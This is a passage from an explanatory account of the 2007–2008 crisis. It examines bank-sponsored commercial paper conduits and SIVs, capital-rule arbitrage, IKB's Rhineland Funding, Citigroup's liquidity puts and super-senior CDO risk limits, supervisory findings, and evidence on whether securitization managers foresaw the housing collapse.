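The researchers also tracked which conduits failed to repay their investors. The amounts in the table come from rating data and total $1.4 trillion, somewhat more than the figure for the US market alone.

| Type of support | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share in default by December 2008 |
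|---|---|---|
| Credit guarantee | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity guarantee | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| SIV support | $104 billion | 16.6% |
| Total | $1,396 billion | 2.5% |

If a conduit closed and nobody confirmed that it had repaid its investors, the researchers counted it as a default, so the 2.5% may be too high.

The banks' losses are far less certain, because few banks published their losses on conduits. Assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, the sponsors would have lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors about $2 billion to $5 billion. State Street, the only bank the study cites with usable figures, had a pre-tax loss of about 23% on $21.8 billion of assets. But many conduits held prime mortgages or assets unrelated to housing, which probably lost less.

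The stock market's reaction also suggests that the risk had stayed with the banks. Over the three days around 9 August, a bank whose conduits had issued paper equal to its equity lost 1.1 percentage points more of its share price than a similar bank with no conduits. The study found no such relationship in any month from January to July.

### Did banks set up conduits to save capital?

Acharya and colleagues argue that an important motive for sponsoring conduits was regulatory arbitrage, which means using a structure to reduce a regulatory requirement without reducing the risk. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. A bank with an equity ratio one standard deviation higher sponsored less of this paper, by an amount equal to 10.4% of the bank's equity, or about 40% of the average amount. Credit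 guarantees, which saved no capital, showed no such pattern. Regulators in Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduits, and banks there sponsored none.

The profits were small enough for capital costs to matter. Deutsche Bank reported fees of €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion, about 0.1%. On $1 billion that is $1 million a year. The study puts the extra cost of financing an asset with 8% capital at

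8% × 5% = 0.4%,

or $4 million, where 5% is the additional return that shareholders demand. A bank that had to hold full capital would thus have lost $3 million a year on the conduit.

This calculation uses the 100% risk weight for ordinary loans. AAA securities with a 20% weight needed only 1.6% capital, which by the same method cost $0.8 million a year. An American bank could have held full capital against them and still made $0.2 million. Capital relief therefore explains conduits full of loans better than conduits full of AAA securities, at least in the United States. Many European banks were still using older capital rules, which gave highly rated securities higher risk weights, so they could save more.

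Arteta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They studied only vehicles that invested in securities for profit, including SIVs, which had about $700 billion of assets in July 2007. Of 148 American and European banks, 35 sponsored at least one. Government ownership helped predict which banks were sponsors, but differences in capital treatment between Europe and the United States did not. Germany's Landesbanken, regional banks under public control, were 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to be sponsors than otherwise similar banks. Banks with better pay practices were less likely to sponsor a vehicle, which suggests some managers were taking risks their shareholders couldn't see.

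In this study too, banks with little equity were more likely to be sponsors. Acharya and colleagues attribute that to a shortage of capital. Arteta and colleagues point out that an expected government rescue is worth most to a bank with little equity, which therefore has more to gain from rare but large risks. The results for credit guarantees favour the first explanation, because thinly capitalized banks that wanted more risk should also have sponsored more conduits with credit guarantees. However, few commercial banks used these guarantees, so the test is not very powerful.

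Both groups later softened their claims. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2012) had called regulatory arbitrage the main motive in a working paper of the same title. The published version of the other study, by Arteta, Carey and colleagues (2020), reports "mixed evidence" that tougher capital rules deter this kind of risk-taking, whereas the working paper had found none. The two results are compatible, because most conduits held loans and invoices and were a substitute for ordinary lending. Saving capital probably explains why banks moved that lending into conduits and chose liquidity guarantees, but it is a weaker explanation of why they wanted so many AAA securities.

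Banks may also have gained little from the loophole. Manela (2016), in *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, describes research with Roni Kisin on 18 American banks that used it. They compared the extra interest each bank paid to borrow through a conduit with the capital it saved, and inferred how much the bank thought that capital was worth. By this measure, raising capital requirements by one percentage point would have cost the 18 banks combined only about $220 million a year. One explanation is that capital rules were easy to avoid and therefore cost little. A small saving could still justify a conduit if the bank thought its guarantee was almost riskless.

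### IKB's Rhineland Funding

IKB Deutsche Industriebank, a mid-sized German bank, sponsored a conduit called Rhineland Funding. Rhineland had $16.7 billion of commercial paper outstanding in January 2007, which made it one of the ten largest bank-sponsored conduits in the world. The others in the top ten belonged to much bigger banks, such as HSBC, Barclays and ING. IKB had given Rhineland a liquidity guarantee. According to Acharya and colleagues, the conduit's assets were mainly American and AAA-rated, and 95% of them were CDOs or similar securities backed by corporate loans.

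By the middle of 2007, Rhineland's commercial paper had grown to $18.6 billion, or 22% of IKB's total assets, according to Arteta and colleagues. The share was below 5% for most sponsors in their study. IKB's figures imply total assets of about $84 billion. If its equity was 4.8% of that, the average among the sponsors, it had about $4 billion to absorb losses. A fall of about 22% in the conduit's assets would have wiped out that equity. Many senior tranches of mortgage CDOs lost far more than 22%, though Rhineland's corporate loan securities may have done much better.

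IKB could have run out of cash before it made any such loss. Across the market, half of the outstanding paper fell due within 28 days. If Rhineland's paper was typical, IKB had to be able to find more than $9 billion in four weeks, while other sponsors were also trying to borrow. IKB failed early in the crisis, as did the state-controlled Sachsen Landesbank, whose $1.3 billion of regulatory capital backed $12.5 billion of conduit paper at the start of 2007. Sachsen needed a bailout on 17 August because it could not honour its guarantees.

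The capital rules did little to restrain IKB. Under the older European rules, a liquidity guarantee required no capital. Under the newer international rules, which some European banks had adopted by 2007, the conversion factor was 20%. With a 20% risk weight for AAA securities, IKB would have needed

$18.6 billion × 20% × 20% × 8% = about $60 million.

The studies of conduits rely on rating reports and published accounts, which do not disclose banks' internal limits, so they cannot show whether IKB limited its guarantee. Any limit on face value must have been more than a fifth of the bank's assets. A limit based on ratings or past losses would have counted very little of the exposure, because the assets were rated AAA and conduits had always been able to renew their paper.

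A full capital charge at the same 20% weight would have been only about $300 million, far too little to cover a serious loss. Acharya and colleagues make the same point about conduits in general, and argue that a full charge would have helped mainly by discouraging banks from setting them up.

### Citigroup's SIVs

Citigroup had promised its SIVs much less than IKB had promised Rhineland. It had committed $10 billion of liquidity to them and by October 2007 had provided $7.6 billion. It had no legal duty to go beyond that commitment, but it then took about $49 billion of the SIVs' assets onto its own balance sheet. That was more than half of its regulatory capital at the start of the year, which Acharya and colleagues put at $90.9 billion.

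Arteta and colleagues found that banks rescued almost all the SIVs they sponsored, usually by buying all the assets or adding new ones to prevent a liquidation. They describe this as honouring an implicit commitment. A bank that let its SIV fail would have saved money at first, but investors might then have stopped lending to its other vehicles or to the bank itself. Refusing was therefore most damaging in a general panic, which was also when the SIVs were most likely to need help.

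No limit based on Citigroup's contracts could have counted more than the $10 billion it had committed. The capital rules counted far less. If the commitment was for a year or less and covered AAA securities, the requirement was

$10 billion × 10% × 20% × 8% = $16 million.

If Citigroup had owned $49 billion of AAA securities from the start, it would have needed $784 million in regulatory capital. A limit on the assets on its balance sheet would have counted none of the structured investment vehicles' (SIVs') assets until Citigroup consolidated them, when it was too late to refuse the position.

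To set a useful limit, risk managers would have had to estimate how much support Citigroup would give its SIVs in a crisis. An estimate well above the contractual amount would have been hard to defend while the SIVs were profitable and needed no help. The bank's liquidity puts on commercial paper issued by CDOs were easier to measure, because those contracts obliged it to buy the paper.

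## Which limits covered Citigroup's liquidity puts and super-senior CDOs?

Citigroup had a limit on the face value of its super-senior CDO positions, and its liquidity puts counted towards it. UBS had no such limit in most of its business lines. Citigroup still wrote down its super-senior positions by $14.3 billion in the last quarter of 2007 alone. One of its trading desks had no super-senior limit, but the positions under the limit were large enough to cause most of the losses.

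Much of the evidence comes from former Citigroup managers who testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in April 2010 and later answered written questions through lawyers. They had reputations to defend, and they contradict one another on some points. Citigroup's bank supervisor had already reached harsher conclusions in 2008.

### How a liquidity put worked

In these deals the CDO funded its super-senior tranche with commercial paper, as a conduit would, instead of selling it as a long-term bond. Citigroup promised to provide the money if the paper became unsaleable or too expensive.

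Nestor Dominguez, a former co-head of Citigroup's business in cash CDOs (those that mainly held actual bonds), explained the terms at a hearing recorded in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Official Transcript* (2010). The promise lasted 364 days, and the bank could renew it. It applied if the CDO temporarily could not issue paper or if the interest rate on the paper rose above a ceiling. American Banker's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* (2008) reports, from Citigroup's annual filing, that this ceiling was at most about 0.4 percentage points above Libor, the benchmark rate for lending between large banks.

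If the CDO could not sell paper below that ceiling, Citigroup had to fund the tranche itself. Dominguez believed the CDO would then automatically issue a ten-year note, paying Libor plus 0.4 points, to Citigroup's broker-dealer (its securities trading company). The group could therefore end up holding a ten-year asset because of a promise that ran for less than a year.

The group could lose heavily on such a note even if the CDO never missed a payment. Suppose that investors come to demand 3 points above Libor for a similar asset. A $1 billion note paying 0.4 points then earns 2.6 points a year too little, or $26 million. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 5%, the shortfall is worth

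$26 million × 7.72 = about $200 million,

where 7.72 is the present value of $1 a year for ten years. Citigroup would have to buy the note at full price and record a loss of about 20%.

The ceiling also made the put easier to trigger than an ordinary promise to replace investors who leave. In August 2007, overnight rates jumped to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark. The ceiling was set against a different benchmark, but the jump could have pushed a CDO past its ceiling while some investors were still willing to lend.

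### What Citigroup earned on the puts

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) obtained written answers that list 17 CDOs with liquidity puts. The first, Grenadier Funding, closed in July 2003, and the last, Tierra Alta, in March 2006. The 17 CDOs together had about $25 billion of commercial paper, an average of roughly $1.5 billion each.

Citigroup's CDO desk earned a one-time fee of 0.5% to 2% of the assets in each deal it arranged. When asked how the bank had measured the risk of the puts, Dominguez said he believed it had valued them at 0.1 percentage points a year. An annual fee at that rate would have earned Citigroup $1 million on each $1 billion, or $25 million on the whole programme.

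The liquidity puts earned a good return on the capital required. A put of less than a year needed no capital under US rules until September 2004. Commissioner Byron Georgiou said the later charge was 0.8%, or $8 million for each $1 billion, so a fee of $1 million would have been a yearly return of 12.5%. If the 20% risk weight for AAA securities also applied, the charge fell to $1.6 million and the return rose to about 62%. These returns leave out the arranging fee and the bank's costs.

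The new charge does not seem to have discouraged further deals. Of the 17 deals, six closed before it took effect and 11 afterwards, with five of those 11 closing by the end of December 2004.

Dominguez denied that capital had been a determining factor. But Georgiou cited another Citigroup executive, who had told the Commission's staff that the bank supported the CDO business with its own capital because super-senior tranches required almost none. Georgiou also cited a Federal Reserve official's estimate that a bank could hold such tranches in its trading book at up to 750 to 800 times the capital behind them. At 800 to 1, $18 billion of tranches would require $22.5 million of capital.

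A 2002 memorandum partly supports Georgiou's suspicion. It went to the Capital Markets Approval Committee, which reviewed new products, before Citigroup wrote its first put. Charles Prince, Citigroup's former chief executive, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the memorandum described the capital treatment the bank expected for such a structure. He couldn't recall Citigroup ever creating a product specifically to avoid capital requirements, and considered it prudent to take capital into account. The memorandum shows at least that the low capital charge was part of the case for the puts from the start.

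### Credit risk and the paper market

Citigroup's managers defended the puts mainly by arguing that the tranche was almost riskless, based on the bank's models and stress tests. This argument was about credit risk, the risk that borrowers would not repay the mortgages. But a put could cost Citigroup money as soon as investors stopped buying the paper, which might happen long before the top tranche missed a payment.

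The managers relied on experience to judge that risk. Murray Barnes, the risk manager responsible for the CDO desk, said "the assumption was the market would always be there". Dominguez described the commercial paper market as large and deep, with a long record of stability under stress. The wider CDO market had also come through the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq war.

The puts would have been fairly safe if the 17 CDOs were likely to lose access to the commercial paper market only for unrelated reasons. Suppose each had a 1% chance a year of needing Citigroup's money. If these events were independent, Citigroup would expect to fund one CDO about every six years, for roughly $1.5 billion, and would almost certainly never have to fund all 17 at once. If the CDOs all depended on the same investors and lost access together, Citigroup would have a 1% chance each year of having to find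 the whole $25 billion. The average is $250 million a year in both cases, and a manager who looked at one put at a time would have seen no difference.

Barnes and Dominguez also disagreed about what the programme was for. Barnes said that even the super-senior positions behind the puts were meant to be held only temporarily. Dominguez said the put programme was the only one designed to stay on the bank's balance sheet, and later wrote that Citigroup had not tried to sell its exposure to these deals. Barnes may have meant only that the bank expected to resell any paper it had to buy. Either way, Citigroup would acquire the position only when the market failed, but Barnes was counting on a working market to reduce it.

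### What the limits covered

Barnes testified in a written statement that, before the market collapse, his group had set a notional limit on super-senior positions, including those retained through the liquidity puts. The CDO business had a separate limit on the bonds it collected for future deals.

Dominguez similarly said that the bank had always looked at the puts as though the assets were on its balance sheet, and that its documents listed the puts' notional amount. Citigroup thus avoided two of the errors described earlier: reducing the puts to a small number because they were contingent, and leaving them out because another company owned the assets.

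Barnes did not give the size of the limit, but it must have been at least $25 billion, the notional amount of the puts alone, if the desk stayed within it. Neither Barnes nor the bank's supervisor reported a breach.

The supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, including Citigroup's main subsidiary, Citibank. Its examiners reviewed the losses and wrote to Citigroup's new chief executive in February 2008. The OCC's *Supervisory Letter 2008-05* (2008) confirms that the US cash CDO desk had super-senior limits, but also identifies a second desk without any. This was the ABS correlation desk, which traded CDO tranches mainly through derivatives. ("ABS" stands for asset-backed securities.)

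| Position | Super-senior notional limit | Amount in autumn 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity puts | Yes | About $25 billion |
| Tranches held by the US cash CDO desk | Yes | Part of about $18 billion |
| Tranches held by the ABS correlation desk | No | Part of about $18 billion |

Citigroup's cash desk could buy super-senior tranches, and its correlation desk could take almost the same risk by selling credit default swaps on them. A limit on the cash desk alone therefore could not cap the group's total exposure. The OCC concluded that Citigroup should have limited synthetic positions, which are created with derivatives, in the same way as cash positions.

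The correlation desk had originally made single tranches to suit particular investors and hedged the risk. When it moved into arranging whole CDOs, its systems did not feed risk information into the group's systems. The desk asked for new limits to support the change, and risk managers gave in after senior business managers backed the request. The OCC thought the new strategy should also have gone to the Capital Markets Approval Committee.

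An earlier review shows what kinds of limits a correlation business had. In October and November 2005 a bank examiner took part in a two-week inspection of Citigroup's structured credit business in London. Vourvoulias (2005), in *Citibank London Correlation Book*, listed the market risk limits:

- interest rate exposure;
- concentration by credit rating;
- credit exposure to a single issuer;
- the share of a debt that creditors recover after a default;
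- correlation, both overall and at different levels of the CDO structure.

The list contains no cap on the face value of super-senior tranches. A very large position in a highly rated tranche backed by many small bonds might have used little of these limits. The traders conceded that their model handled super-senior tranches poorly, and one of the bank's reserves against pricing errors excluded those tranches. The memo covers a book with many corporate credits, two years before the losses, so it can't show exactly which limits the ABS correlation desk had in 2007.

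Vourvoulias also found that the approval committee had never approved correlation trading as a business. It at first approved synthetic CDOs one deal at a time, but stopped reviewing each deal regularly once Citigroup's London desk had limits on its whole portfolio. Those limits did not measure the size of the super-senior position. At UBS, by contrast, controllers examined individual trades but there was no ceiling on the total.

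### Puts that the bank supervisor could not see

An OCC examiner told the Commission's staff that the liquidity puts "were not reported in any risk system that we had", but Dominguez maintained that Citigroup had itemized them. Both may be true. Citibank, the part of the group that the OCC supervised, provided the puts, but Citigroup ran the CDO business outside Citibank. The CDO desk could therefore have known the full amount of the puts while the systems that the OCC used for Citibank contained none of it.

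Vourvoulias said that in London, too, risk managers did not monitor risk separately for each legal entity in the group. The witnesses disagreed about which entity would bear a loss. Georgiou thought it would be Citibank, because it had made the promise. Dominguez said it would be the broker-dealer, because the ten-year notes would go there.

Even a full count by trading desk would not have shown how much of the group's exposure depended on subprime mortgages. The mortgage trading business tracked concentrations by type of collateral, and the OCC considered its staff experienced enough to escape significant losses. The CDO desks had no comparable limit. The letter criticizes the lack of a clear total by underlying collateral, which made examiners doubt that senior managers had ever known about all the subprime exposures.

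### A limit sized for almost no loss

Barnes said his group set limits based on its estimates of extreme losses. In written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, he described the three stress tests that Citigroup applied to its trading businesses.

The first test applied the price movements from every 65-business-day period since the late 1990s to the bank's current positions and ranked the resulting gains and losses. The second added together the worst 65-day loss from each source of risk, as if they had all happened at once. The second test was usually much harsher, because gains on one position could not offset losses on another. But before September 2007 both tests showed a loss of zero on the super-senior tranches, because the tranches had never lost value in the historical data.

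In the third test, risk managers used their judgement to estimate a three-month loss so severe that the chance of a worse one was 3 in 10,000. Citigroup chose that probability because it matched the default risk implied by its AA rating. Before 2007 the managers assumed that the spread on super-senior tranches, the extra interest investors demand on them, might rise by up to half. Barnes conceded that the loss was immaterial in absolute terms.

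An increase of half sounds severe, but the spread was tiny. If it started at 0.1 percentage points, half of that is 0.05 points. Over ten years at the same 5% discount rate, the loss on $43 billion is

0.05% × 7.72 × $43 billion = about $166 million.

Even with a starting spread of 0.4 points, the loss would have been only about $660 million. Citigroup actually wrote down $14.3 billion in one quarter, about a third of the value of the positions.

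Barnes did not explain how his group turned these estimates into a notional limit. A simple way to set one is to divide the largest loss the bank will accept by the share of the position it expects to lose in the stress scenario. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical maximum loss of $200 million.

| Assumed loss on the tranches | Notional limit |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | $50 billion |
| 5% | $4 billion |
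| 33% | About $600 million |

If the bank assumes a loss of 0.4% (roughly the first estimate above), it could hold all $43 billion and remain within the limit. If it assumes no loss, the calculation sets no ceiling. The error in the stress test therefore carries over into the limit, even though the limit is measured only in face value.

Bushnell, Citigroup's chief risk officer until late 2007, pointed out that the $43 billion position was less than 2% of the group's $2.3 trillion of assets. That comparison made the position look unimportant, but it equaled about 47% of the $90.9 billion of regulatory capital that Citigroup had at the start of 2007. A loss of one third on the position would have used up nearly a sixth of that capital.

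### Why nobody used a harsher assumption

Bushnell doubted that a stress test with a 30% to 40% fall in house prices would have seemed reasonable before the crisis. Risk managers could have run one, but he thought others would have questioned its results. Even doubling the worst loss in the historical record would not have been enough. All four managers on the panel emphasized how unexpected the housing collapse was, and Commissioner Peter Wallison largely agreed.

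But Citigroup could have seen that the tranches were fragile without predicting such a fall. When Georgiou asked how BBB bonds could turn into AAA securities, Barnes cited the 5% of losses that the lowest part of each mortgage deal would absorb. According to the transcript, Bushnell then said that the CDO's lower tranches provided another 30% to 50% of protection, and used 40% as an example.

These figures match the earlier example of a CDO of BBB slices, in which the super-senior tranche starts to lose money once mortgage losses reach 6.2%. The 40% protection beneath that tranche is a share of the thin BBB slices, not of the mortgages, so adding it to the protection beneath the slices would wrongly suggest that the tranche was safe until mortgage losses reached about 45%.

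The managers disagreed about how closely the bank had examined the collateral. Dominguez said the bank had analyzed the underlying assets extensively, and that his desk asked traders about the price of every bond that went into a CDO. Prince did not believe Citigroup had used its own models to assess the mortgage securities in its CDOs before 2007, and he described relying on ratings as standard in the industry. Checking market prices could identify a bond that looked worse than similar bonds, but could not show that the whole market was overpriced.

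Citigroup acted on its worries about subprime mortgages. Its CDO business spent 2007 reducing its holdings of lower tranches and of bonds awaiting sale, according to Barnes and to Thomas Maheras, the former co-head of the investment bank. Maheras added that Citigroup's main forecast was already for house prices to fall that year. But in *Testimony of Thomas Maheras* (2010), he stated that he had still considered the super-senior holdings safe that summer and autumn. The bank thus worked hardest on the positions it recognized as risky and left the super-senior holdings, its largest position, alone.

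### Did Citigroup choose to keep the tranches?

Besides the puts, Citigroup directly owned about $18 billion of super-senior tranches by the autumn of 2007. Dominguez told the hearing that the bank had sold most of its super-senior tranches and that, outside the put programme, it "got caught" with the rest when the market froze. He recalled that buyers became hard to find in August 2007. The OCC instead found that Citigroup had changed its business model so it could keep large parts of its deals, because selling or hedging the super-senior tranches would have reduced its income.

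The deals' dates support the OCC's explanation. The list in the written answers contains 30 CDOs whose super-senior tranches Citigroup held directly. Of these, 26 had closed by the end of March 2007, more than four months before the market froze, and the other four closed between June and August. The list doesn't show the size of each position or when Citigroup acquired it, so a few late deals could account for a large share of the holdings. But if Citigroup had been trying to sell all its tranches, it would probably not have had so many left from 2006.

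The dates also suggest that direct holdings replaced the puts. Only four of the 30 deals closed before Tierra Alta, the last CDO with a put, and the fifth closed the day after it. Cordell and colleagues found that later deals lost far more, so by moving from puts to direct holdings, Citigroup took on super-senior tranches from the worst years.

Maheras argued that the losses came from business done for clients, not from risky bets by the bank. Investors did want some of the lower tranches but, as at UBS, keeping the top tranche helped the bank complete the deal and earn its fee. The whole cash CDO business brought in about $400 million a year in revenue in 2005 and 2006, and the write-down in the last quarter of 2007 equalled almost 36 years of that revenue.

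### Valued at par until mid-2007

Through 30 June 2007 Citigroup generally valued its super-senior tranches at par, so there was no price fall that could have prompted Barnes's group to lower the limit. The bank compared the tranches with recently sold AAA tranches that were first in line for payment. Those were still selling at similar spreads, so the bank saw no need to mark down its own.

This method compared one confident buyer's price with another's. The comparison group included tranches backed by loans to indebted companies, which didn't depend on house prices. Even for mortgage CDOs, the price of a new deal depended on banks and insurers that used much the same ratings and models as Citigroup. The price could stay steady until those buyers stopped buying, after which there was no price.

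By September no new CDOs were coming to market, so Citigroup built a model to estimate the payments from the underlying mortgages. The model forecast house prices, employment and interest rates, estimated how many borrowers would default, and worked out which bonds and then which CDO tranches would receive the money. Its first result, for the end of September, was a very small markdown. Citigroup took the fourth-quarter write-downs as the forecasts worsened.

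The OCC considered Citigroup's valuation method broadly in line with market practice but noted that it still relied partly on spreads from corporate loan deals. A method that started from the value of the collateral would have produced larger write-downs, so panicked marking alone doesn't explain the reported losses. Dominguez knew of no missed payments on the tranches before he left in November 2007, although some missed payments later.

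### How $25 billion of paper reached the balance sheet

When investors stopped renewing the CDOs' commercial paper in the summer of 2007, Citigroup bought the paper as it came due instead of waiting for the puts to take effect. According to American Banker, Citigroup regarded this as economically equivalent to honouring the puts, but thought it would make it easier to bring back outside investors if the market recovered.

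The market did not recover, and by the end of the year Citigroup owned all $25 billion. In December it consolidated the CDOs, bringing their assets and debts into its own accounts. This was separate from its rescue of the SIVs.

Consolidation added only about $400 million to the balance sheet, presumably because the paper was already on it. By then, the puts had already harmed Citigroup. One limit had counted them at full value from the beginning and correctly measured how much paper the bank might have to buy, but by the summer of 2007 the bank could no longer refuse to buy it.

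### From $13 billion to about $55 billion

On 15 October 2007, Citigroup told the public that its investment bank had $13 billion of subprime exposure. A presentation to the board's audit and risk committee, dated the same day, also included the other positions. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave the figures in a question to Prince.

| Position in the October presentation | Amount |
|---|---|
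| Subprime exposure | $13 billion |
| Super-senior tranches held directly | $16 billion |
| Liquidity and par puts | $27 billion |
| Total given by the Commission | $55 billion |

The three rounded amounts add up to $56 billion. On 4 November Citigroup announced that it had about $43 billion of super-senior exposure, which it later split into $18 billion of tranches and $25 billion of commercial paper. This split differs slightly from October's, but the total is the same. The increase from $13 billion to about $55 billion in three weeks therefore came from including positions the bank had already counted, not from new purchases.

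Prince wrote that he had not prepared or reviewed the presentation before the meeting. When he read it later, he found it consistent with the view that subprime exposure was $13 billion, because it listed the super-senior positions separately. He said people inside and outside the bank considered those positions "fundamentally different in character" from the subprime positions that were already losing money.

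At UBS, senior managers' reports left out the hedged tranches, so the total was hard to find. Citigroup's board committee received the total, but late and under headings that kept most of it out of the subprime figure. The OCC found that directors had heard during 2007 that Citigroup's subprime exposure was much smaller than its competitors'. That claim was based on the consumer bank's cautious lending, and the discussion had largely ignored the investment bank's CDOs.

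The SEC sued Citigroup over its public statements. *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015), a New Economic Perspectives opinion article critical of the FCIC, describes the case as a securities fraud suit over Citigroup's claim that it had little exposure to subprime losses. In July 2010 Citigroup agreed to pay $75 million to settle, without admitting or denying the allegations. The penalty was about 0.5% of the $14.3 billion write-down. Citigroup also lost far more on its other positions. *Citigroup* (2014), a law review case study, puts its write-downs on all loans and investments from mid-2007 to the end of 2009 at more than $130 billion.

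## Did the limits fail through bad measurement or weak authority?

A limit can fail because the bank's risk department misjudges an asset using a wrong model, or because the department judges the asset correctly but lacks the influence to hold a profitable business to the limit. Better measurement would fix only the first problem. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012) distinguish these two causes in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, a study of American banks.

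They also repeat Stulz's 2008 warning that a bad outcome is not in itself evidence of a risk management failure. A bank may understand a risk, accept it and then be unlucky. UBS could not claim this about its super-senior tranches because, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, it did not know the extent of its subprime exposure until August 2007.

### Two supervisors' explanations

The Commission's account of UBS suggests that the limits failed through bad measurement. The people who built up the super-senior tranches trusted the bank's controls, and those controls could restrain a business when they detected a risk, as they did with leveraged finance. If the reports had shown $50 billion of these tranches, they would have gone to managers with a record of refusing risks. Better measurement might therefore have been enough at UBS, although those managers also trusted the AAA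 rating.

At Citigroup, the OCC found that risk management "had insufficient authority or failed to exercise its authority". Risk staff on the trading desks seem to have reported problems to their superiors properly, but the bank routinely left the decisions to senior business managers. In the examiners' words, risk managers "stood down" over the ABS correlation desk's new limits. The examiners found no major problem area in which independent risk managers had visibly restrained the bank.

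The examiners' clearest example is Citigroup's leveraged lending, which had nothing to do with CDOs. Risk managers let the limit on bridge loans (short-term loans meant to be replaced soon by longer-term debt) and junior debt rise from $8 billion to $20 billion, although the bank knew that lending standards in this business were slipping. The limit on all loans in the pipeline rose from $35 billion in June 2005 to $100 billion in March 2007, all of which could be used for leveraged loans. The examiners found no evidence that risk managers had reported the larger increase to the board.

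These limits were in plain dollars, and the risk managers still raised them. They might also have raised a gross limit on super-senior tranches if the desk had reached it and asked for a higher one.

| Position | Did the bank's figures show its size? | What did risk managers do? |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, super-senior tranches | No, reports to senior managers left out hedged positions | Nobody had to ask them for a higher limit |
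| UBS, leveraged finance | Yes | Repeatedly refused deals |
| Citigroup, liquidity puts and cash CDO desk | Yes, at face value | Set a limit based on very small expected losses |
| Citigroup, ABS correlation desk | Not in the group's risk systems | Gave way on new limits and set none for super-seniors |
| Citigroup, leveraged loans | Yes | Approved much higher limits |

The two leveraged lending rows come closest to a fair comparison, because both banks could see how much they were lending. UBS held back while Citigroup expanded, which suggests a difference in authority or in appetite for risk.

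Part of the contrast may reflect differences between the investigators. The Commission built on UBS's own inquiry, which did not try to weigh the causes against each other. The OCC accepted that Citigroup's managers had relied on the ratings and on the lower tranches' protection, but considered the emphasis on income and on a high place in the industry rankings "more significant". The OCC had supervised Citibank throughout the build-up and had its own reasons to blame the bank's management. But it made these criticisms in a confidential letter to the chief executive, where they could do little for its public reputation.

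Giving Citigroup's risk managers more authority would not have been enough to save the bank either. Its stress tests showed almost no loss on the super-senior tranches, so the managers would have had no figures to justify refusing them.

### Did securitization managers expect house prices to fall?

If the people who made and traded mortgage securities knew that the housing market was about to collapse, they would have learned nothing new from better risk figures. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether such people knew by looking at what they did with their own homes. A manager who is paid to complete deals may keep quiet about a danger at work, but still has a strong reason to avoid losing money on a house.

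The researchers selected 400 mid-level securitization managers from the attendance list of an industry conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. The sample included 16 people from Citigroup and nine each from UBS and Merrill Lynch. For comparison, they chose 400 analysts who followed the shares of large companies outside homebuilding, and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property. They used public records to trace each person's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

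If managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. The table shows 2005 transactions per 100 homeowners in each group.

| Group | Sold a home without replacing it | Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one |
|---|---|---|
| Securitization managers | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| Equity analysts | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Lawyers | 6.0 | 8.2 |

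The securitization managers made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did. This difference is adjusted for age and for owning several homes, and is unlikely to be chance. The difference between the managers and the lawyers is smaller and statistically weak. The gap between managers and analysts was widest in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme than in New York, but that comparison included only 52 people.

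Cheng and colleagues also calculated that all three groups would have done better by keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000 and never trading again. The securitization managers' trades cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trades did. Within the securitization group, people who issued the securities did about six points worse than those who invested in them, although critics most often suspect the issuers of having known the truth.

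Another possible explanation for the purchases is that securitization managers, who earned large bonuses during the boom, simply wanted bigger houses. But people who expected the bonuses to stop should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and the average price the managers paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times income. They also don't appear to have borrowed heavily so that their lenders would bear the loss, since their typical mortgage stayed at about 80% of the price and they showed no clear preference for states where a lender can claim only the house.

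This is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry saw the crash coming. It is weaker evidence about super-senior tranches, because the managers were not subprime borrowers, and someone could be optimistic about a house in Connecticut and still doubt a CDO full of subprime bonds. The researchers could not see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, though they note that such bets were difficult and costly. They also accept that bad incentives could have caused the optimism, since people who earn more by believing something may come to believe it. The result therefore does not rule out the banks' pay schemes as a cause.

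### Pay, growth and cheap capital

The Swiss regulator found no deliberate recklessness at UBS, but it objected to large severance payments to some of those responsible and regarded the board's growth targets as a catalyst for the losses. The OCC concluded that Citigroup had kept super-senior tranches in pursuit of income.

Capital rules could make such a position look profitable to anyone who earned a bonus on it. From 2002, American banks needed 1.6% capital for an AAA securitization tranche in the banking book and 8% for an AAA corporate bond. If $1 billion of either earned the 0.2 percentage points assumed earlier, the yearly income would be $2 million, and the return on capital would be

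$2 million ÷ $16 million = 12.5% for the tranche

$2 million ÷ $80 million = 2.5% for the corporate bond.

A manager whose performance depended on return on capital would choose the tranche, even if its low yield barely paid for the risk.

Every American bank faced these rules, but most held very few such tranches. Erel and colleagues estimated the holdings of 231 publicly traded bank holding companies at the end of 2006 from the banks' reports to regulators. They counted all tranches rated A or better without government backing, a much wider class than super-senior CDOs. The typical bank had less than 0.2% of its assets in these tranches, while fourteen banks with large trading operations averaged about 5%.

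| Bank | On the balance sheet | Including conduits and SIVs |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 5.8% of assets | 10.7% of assets |
| Bank of America | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| JP Morgan Chase | 1.1% | 4.3% |

The second column is an upper bound because conduits also held other assets. Citigroup's figure is about $201 billion, and a 60% loss on that amount would have wiped out its shareholders' equity.

The researchers then looked for what the heavy holders had in common. The best predictor of heavy holdings was whether a bank securitized loans itself. The 49 banks that did so held 1.5 percentage points more of their assets in highly rated tranches than otherwise similar banks. The researchers found no such relationship when they ran the same test on government-backed mortgage securities, so these banks did not simply favor mortgage bonds in general.

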